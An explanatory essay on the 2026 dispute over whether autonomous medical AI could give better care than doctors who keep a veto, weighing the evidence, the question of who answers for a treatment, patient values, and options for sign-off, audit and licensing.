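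The maker of an autonomous system can insure it much as a doctor buys malpractice cover. Digital Diagnostics insures its program for detecting diabetic eye disease and accepts liability for injuries the program causes. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to examine the error rate before setting a premium. The error rate is easier to examine for one eye test than for software that plans any treatment, whose mistakes may take years to appear. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects autonomous AI to outperform doctors, says in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that nobody has yet settled who would be responsible for its mistakes. He also thinks people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. If juries feel the same way, they may award more for the same injury when software caused it, and makers would then pay higher premiums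 than doctors even if their software harms fewer patients.

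## Should the doctor keep the last word if software judges better?

Emanuel expects hospitals to use autonomous AI, so he asks who will answer for its mistakes. In August 2026, he and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that software will soon treat some patients better if no doctor can overrule it. Doctors responded fiercely online, and Prasad wrote that he hadn't seen them so angry since people started calling them "providers". He still thought the paper's central claim was entirely possible.

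### The argument for AI alone

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, confine their claim to medicine's cognitive work, which leaves out physical procedures such as surgery. They argue in four steps:

1. Large language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
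2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. A doctor who checks the software's work on those tasks will therefore probably make care worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some kinds of clinical work, "maybe many", by 2030. According to epocrates, they call their conclusion "unsettling" but probable.

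Much of the evidence for the first step concerns diagnosis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. In another, a Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

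They also cite a 2023 treatment trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days. The assistant may have been faster because it was available every day, whereas a physician usually changes a dose at an appointment. That would be a good reason to use it, but not evidence that it judges doses better.

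The third step rests mainly on the research on human-AI pairs discussed earlier. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. Under the override condition, a doctor would improve on such a system only if the share of its errors she corrected were more than 999 times (0.999/0.001) the share of its correct recommendations she spoiled. Even if she caught every error, she would do more harm than good by spoiling more than one correct recommendation in 999.

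But the 99.9% figure is hypothetical. Graders rated the online clinic's software optimal in 77.1% of visits. If only an optimal recommendation counted as right, a doctor's ratio would have to exceed 0.771/0.229, or about 3.4. A doctor who corrected 40% of the errors and spoiled 10% of the good advice would have a ratio of 4.

The fourth step also goes further than the evidence, because most of the experiments let people override the software whenever they liked. A pharmacist who can block a drug only when the record shows a severe allergy to it will rarely block good advice, however accurate the software is.

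Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess, where an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams. But chess players agree on what counts as winning and can see the whole board, while the woman with chest pain and her doctor have no agreed definition of success and only incomplete information about her condition.

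Three of the four authors have business interests in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which provides online primary care, and his son Neal Khosla runs Curai. The Medical Republic's hostile commentary *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in healthcare companies. These interests justify checking the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong. The medical associations that oppose it also have an interest, since their members earn their living by making these decisions.

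### Better care on paper

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel largely agrees. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blamed on the lack of arrangements for regulation, liability and payment. Insurers, for example, have no payment category for care without a clinician, as epocrates points out.

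A rule that a doctor must approve every plan makes it hard to find out whether her approval helps. A hospital could partly avoid this problem by having the software record a plan before the doctor sees the case. Specialists could then compare that plan with the doctor's, but where the two differed, the hospital would know only how patients fared under the doctor's. To learn how patients fare under the software's plan, researchers would have to assign them at random to that plan or the doctor's final one. They could reasonably start with cases in which specialists consider both plans acceptable.

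The physician Sumant Ranji doubts that good scores on the five tasks mean good care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring what staff do. Some of those process measures were closely linked to better outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. Quality measures also often missed things patients care about, such as trust and communication. He thinks researchers are repeating the mistake with AI, and points to the randomised trial in Kenya, in which treatment plans improved but treatment failures didn't measurably fall.

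Ranji's general point is sound, but the Kenyan trial is weak evidence against Emanuel's essay. No patient in it received care from AI alone, and clinicians sometimes ignored good warnings, which Emanuel could fairly say is the problem he describes. Ranji's standard also applies to the rule he would keep for now, that a doctor must approve the software's plans. None of the trials described here shows that patients do better under that rule when the software is more accurate than the doctor.

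The medical associations base their position less on outcomes than on their view of what doctors should do. The American College of Physicians wants AI kept to "a supportive role". In the week the essay appeared, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that keeps doctors responsible for navigating uncertainty, balancing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. Giving doctors these duties doesn't show that they perform them better than software would.

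In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The woman with a suspected clot would certainly want someone there to examine her and take blood. But Whyte's question combines this with the separate issue of whether she should want that person to overrule a more accurate estimate of her risk.

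### The doorman

Robert Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. His book *A Giant Leap* was one of the essay's targets, because he had predicted that doctors with AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". He replied in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen".

The doorman comes from *Alchemy*, a book by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. As Infostart's *A portás, akit nem lett volna szabad kirúgni* (2026) retells it, a hotel manager replaces the doorman with a revolving door to save money. Bookings then start to fall because guests miss the man who greeted them by name, found them taxis and recommended restaurants. The manager had assumed that the most visible part of the job was all of it. Wachter thinks people make the same mistake if they reduce a doctor's job to diagnosing illness and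 selecting treatment.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees with the essay that AI will eventually be able to work out what is wrong from the facts of a messy, real case, which many doctors had expected to remain a human skill. He disagrees with it about everything else doctors bring to a patient, which he expects patients to go on valuing. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine this is and how long it will last.

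In their reply in the same post, Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend AI against Bean's study, but Emanuel doesn't deny that doctors have other work to do. He told Southwick that empathy and connecting with patients are becoming more important, and that medical schools should change their training to match. He also expects hospitals to need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack shuts down the computers.

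The doorman argument supports keeping doctors more strongly than it supports giving them the last word. A hotel can install an automatic door and still pay someone to greet the guests. Similarly, a doctor could examine a patient, explain the options and comfort him without the authority to change the dose the software chose. The argument supports a veto only if doctors, in doing the rest of their job, learn facts that should change the treatment. For example, a patient might tell a doctor he trusts, but not a program, that he has stopped taking his tablets.

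Doctors often miss facts about a patient's life that should change the treatment. Sensible Medicine's *When Evidence Fails Context* describes a study that sent actors with hidden recorders to physicians across Chicago. One played a man with worsening asthma who had lost his job and could no longer afford his inhaler. The actor was trained to mention the job loss but not the inhaler. A good doctor would have asked whether he could still afford it and prescribed something cheaper. One physician said he was sorry about the job, mentioned the economy and asked about allergies. Only about one in five clinicians in the study provided the right care.

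Doctors did better in a follow-up study after researchers recorded their visits and told them which clues they had missed. The post also attributes the missed clues to appointments of 10 to 15 minutes, which software could lengthen by taking over other work. Doctors may therefore be able to do this part of the job, but the study shows that requiring their approval doesn't guarantee they will do it.

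The rest of the job isn't safe from automation either. According to KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Wachter calls AI the first technology to replicate things doctors thought only they could do, including demonstrating empathy. When the physician and bioethicist John Lantos was a patient, he found that his doctors were excellent at high-tech treatment, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. Lantos is only one patient, and an unusually well-informed one, but his experience casts some doubt on the assumption that machines will do the technical work and people will do the explaining.

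### What is left when the forecast is right

In October 2026, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued that people must continue to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. The Chicago study is relevant to the first, but no improvement in forecasting would make software better at the other two.

The patient bears most of the risk of treatment. If the woman with chest pain takes the anticoagulant and bleeds, she is the one harmed, whether the doctor or the software recommended the drug. Her doctor risks a lawsuit and a guilty conscience, which may matter a great deal to the doctor but are hardly a reason to let the doctor choose for her.

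An insurer can pay for a bad outcome, but owning it also means answering for the decision. A doctor can explain her choice of treatment to a patient's widow and admit that it was wrong, but she can do this honestly only if she could have chosen differently. If she had no power to refuse the plan, she would be apologising for someone else's decision, like the human in Elish's "moral crumple zone". Wanting doctors to own outcomes is therefore a reason to give them a veto, but a veto may also mean more wrong treatments. In the invented example used earlier, the doctor's overrides led to two fewer correct treatments in every 100, and it isn't obvious that having someone to answer for the decision is worth that.

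A treatment choice also depends on how much each possible result matters. Suppose two men have the same early prostate cancer, and both want treatment. Surgery and radiotherapy would control the cancer equally well. To use invented numbers, surgery leaves 20 men in 100 with lasting leakage of urine and 2 with lasting bowel trouble, while radiotherapy leaves 5 with leakage and 10 with bowel trouble. Let *L* be how bad leakage would be for a man and *B* how bad bowel trouble would be. The expected harm is

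surgery: 0.20 × *L* + 0.02 × *B*

radiotherapy: 0.05 × *L* + 0.10 × *B*.

Surgery is the better choice when 0.08 × *B* is greater than 0.15 × *L*, or when a man minds bowel trouble more than about 1.9 times as much as leakage. The first man minds it three times as much, so he should have surgery, which has an expected harm of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for radiotherapy. The second man minds leakage twice as much as bowel trouble, so he should have radiotherapy, which has an expected harm of 0.20, compared with 0.42 for surgery. Both men accept the same forecast. Even if software made it perfectly accurate, choosing a treatment would still require knowing how much the patient minds each side effect.

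Suppose the software could also predict, from a man's records and a short conversation, which treatment he would pick. The surgeon would still need him to make that choice and consent to it, because even a correct prediction doesn't give permission to operate. For an unconscious patient, a good guess may be the best anyone can do, but doctors can ask these two men what they want.

The patient decides how much each possible outcome matters and whether to consent to treatment. The doctor's claim to the last word therefore has to rest on being better than software at finding out what the patient wants, or at protecting the patient from a recommendation that ignores those wishes.

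### Whose ranking of outcomes?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in 2019, using Watson for Oncology as her example. She argued that a program that ranks treatments must also rank outcomes. If its designers fix that ranking and nobody can see it, medicine could return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is good for the patient. In the prostate example, a program that only counted side effects would find 22 per 100 men after surgery and 15 after radiotherapy, so it would recommend radiotherapy to everyone. The first man would then get the wrong treatment for his own priorities, even though the software had made no factual mistake.

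McDougall wanted designers to build software that adjusts to each patient's values, and thought it could help patients and doctors decide together. The PETRUSHKA tool already does something like this for antidepressants. Software can also present the same question in several ways, which is useful because people often answer differently when told "90 in 100 survive" than when told "10 in 100 die". A plan should show which of its assumptions about values came from the patient and which the software guessed.

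Doctors also impose their own rankings, and they seldom write them down. A surgeon who believes that removing a cancer easily justifies leakage may never think to ask whether the patient agrees. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with different habits, but a second hospital may run the same program. A bad ranking is easier to correct in one program, though, than in the habits of many surgeons.

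Doctors do not always put patients' results first when asked about AI. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a national survey of about 2,700 physicians, 65.8% valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy. The survey forced them to choose between the two, and some may have doubted that the model would work as well for their own patients. But a patient would have good reason to object if she learned that her doctor had overruled better advice for the sake of autonomy.

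The survey can't show what patients want, which probably depends on the decision. Someone happy for software to renew his blood pressure tablets may want a surgeon he has met to recommend his operation. To find out, researchers would need to ask about particular decisions and tell people how often the doctor and the software are each right.

### Sign-off, audit or choice

A hospital can use different rules for different medical decisions. It could require a doctor's sign-off on every case, require it only above a certain level of risk, let the software act and audit the results, or let each patient choose. The table shows how these options would work for four decisions.

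| Decision | Sign-off on every case | Sign-off above a risk level | Audit afterwards | Patient's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a stable blood pressure drug | Takes much of doctors' time to catch few errors | Doctors see patients with new symptoms or abnormal tests | Suits errors that do little harm before someone finds them | Easy to offer |
| Adjusting insulin | Too slow for several doses a day at home | Doctors see doses outside set limits | Glucose readings soon reveal errors, but a severe low can come first | Possible if the patient can report readings reliably |
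| Anticoagulant for a suspected clot | Feasible, since a doctor is present, but rushed | Nearly every case would qualify | Too late for a fatal bleed | Little time to choose an adviser |
| Surgery or radiotherapy for early prostate cancer | Costs little, because specialists see the patient anyway | Every case would qualify | Results take years | There is time to hear both advisers |

Having doctors sign off on every case leaves them less attention for each one, even though it sounds like the safest option. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Nicholson Price argues that this problem is worst in hospitals with less money, and that teaching medical students about AI won't end automation bias.

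Doctors could catch more errors in the same time by reviewing only the riskier cases. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong, and doctors have 500 minutes to review them. If they review all 1,000, they have 30 seconds for each and might catch one error in ten, or 2 in total. If they spend five minutes on each of the 100 riskiest cases, and those contain 12 of the errors, they might catch 60% of them, or about 7. But this depends on picking the right 100. A random 100 would contain only about 2 errors, and the doctors would catch about one, fewer than if they reviewed all 1,000.

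A case may be risky because the software is likely to be wrong or because a mistake would be disastrous. A hospital should consider both, since a program can report high confidence in a drug recommendation that turns out to be fatal.

Audit suits decisions that doctors can reverse and whose results appear quickly. It is also better than case-by-case review at finding some faults. A doctor approving a dose for one elderly woman may not notice that it is slightly high, but an auditor reviewing doses for 500 elderly patients can see that they are high on average.

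Doctors seem open to dividing the work by task. In the national survey, 73.7% named decisions covered by standard guidelines as a good place to start using AI that prescribes drugs, and 55.2% named decisions about extending a patient's current treatment. Only 1.7% answered "None".

The two sides of the *JAMA* dispute also agree on the idea of licensing clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel, with Alon Bergman, have called for autonomous clinical AI to be licensed much as doctors are, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) discuss the same idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. They note that most of the AI tools the FDA had cleared were for narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas language models already support diagnosis and treatment more broadly. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, then before Congress, would have let AI prescribe drugs without human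 sign-off, which they thought might still be too big a step. A licence could be narrower, allowing a program to renew a prescription but not to start one.

Letting patients choose respects their authority over their own treatment only if they have a real alternative. If a visit to a doctor costs $200 and the software costs $4, many people will use the software because they can't afford the doctor. Wachter's term "economy class" would then fit the people who use AI alone, even if Emanuel is right that it gives better care. If he is right, patients who pay extra for a doctor's veto would be buying worse treatment, and they would need to see the error rates with and without the veto before paying.
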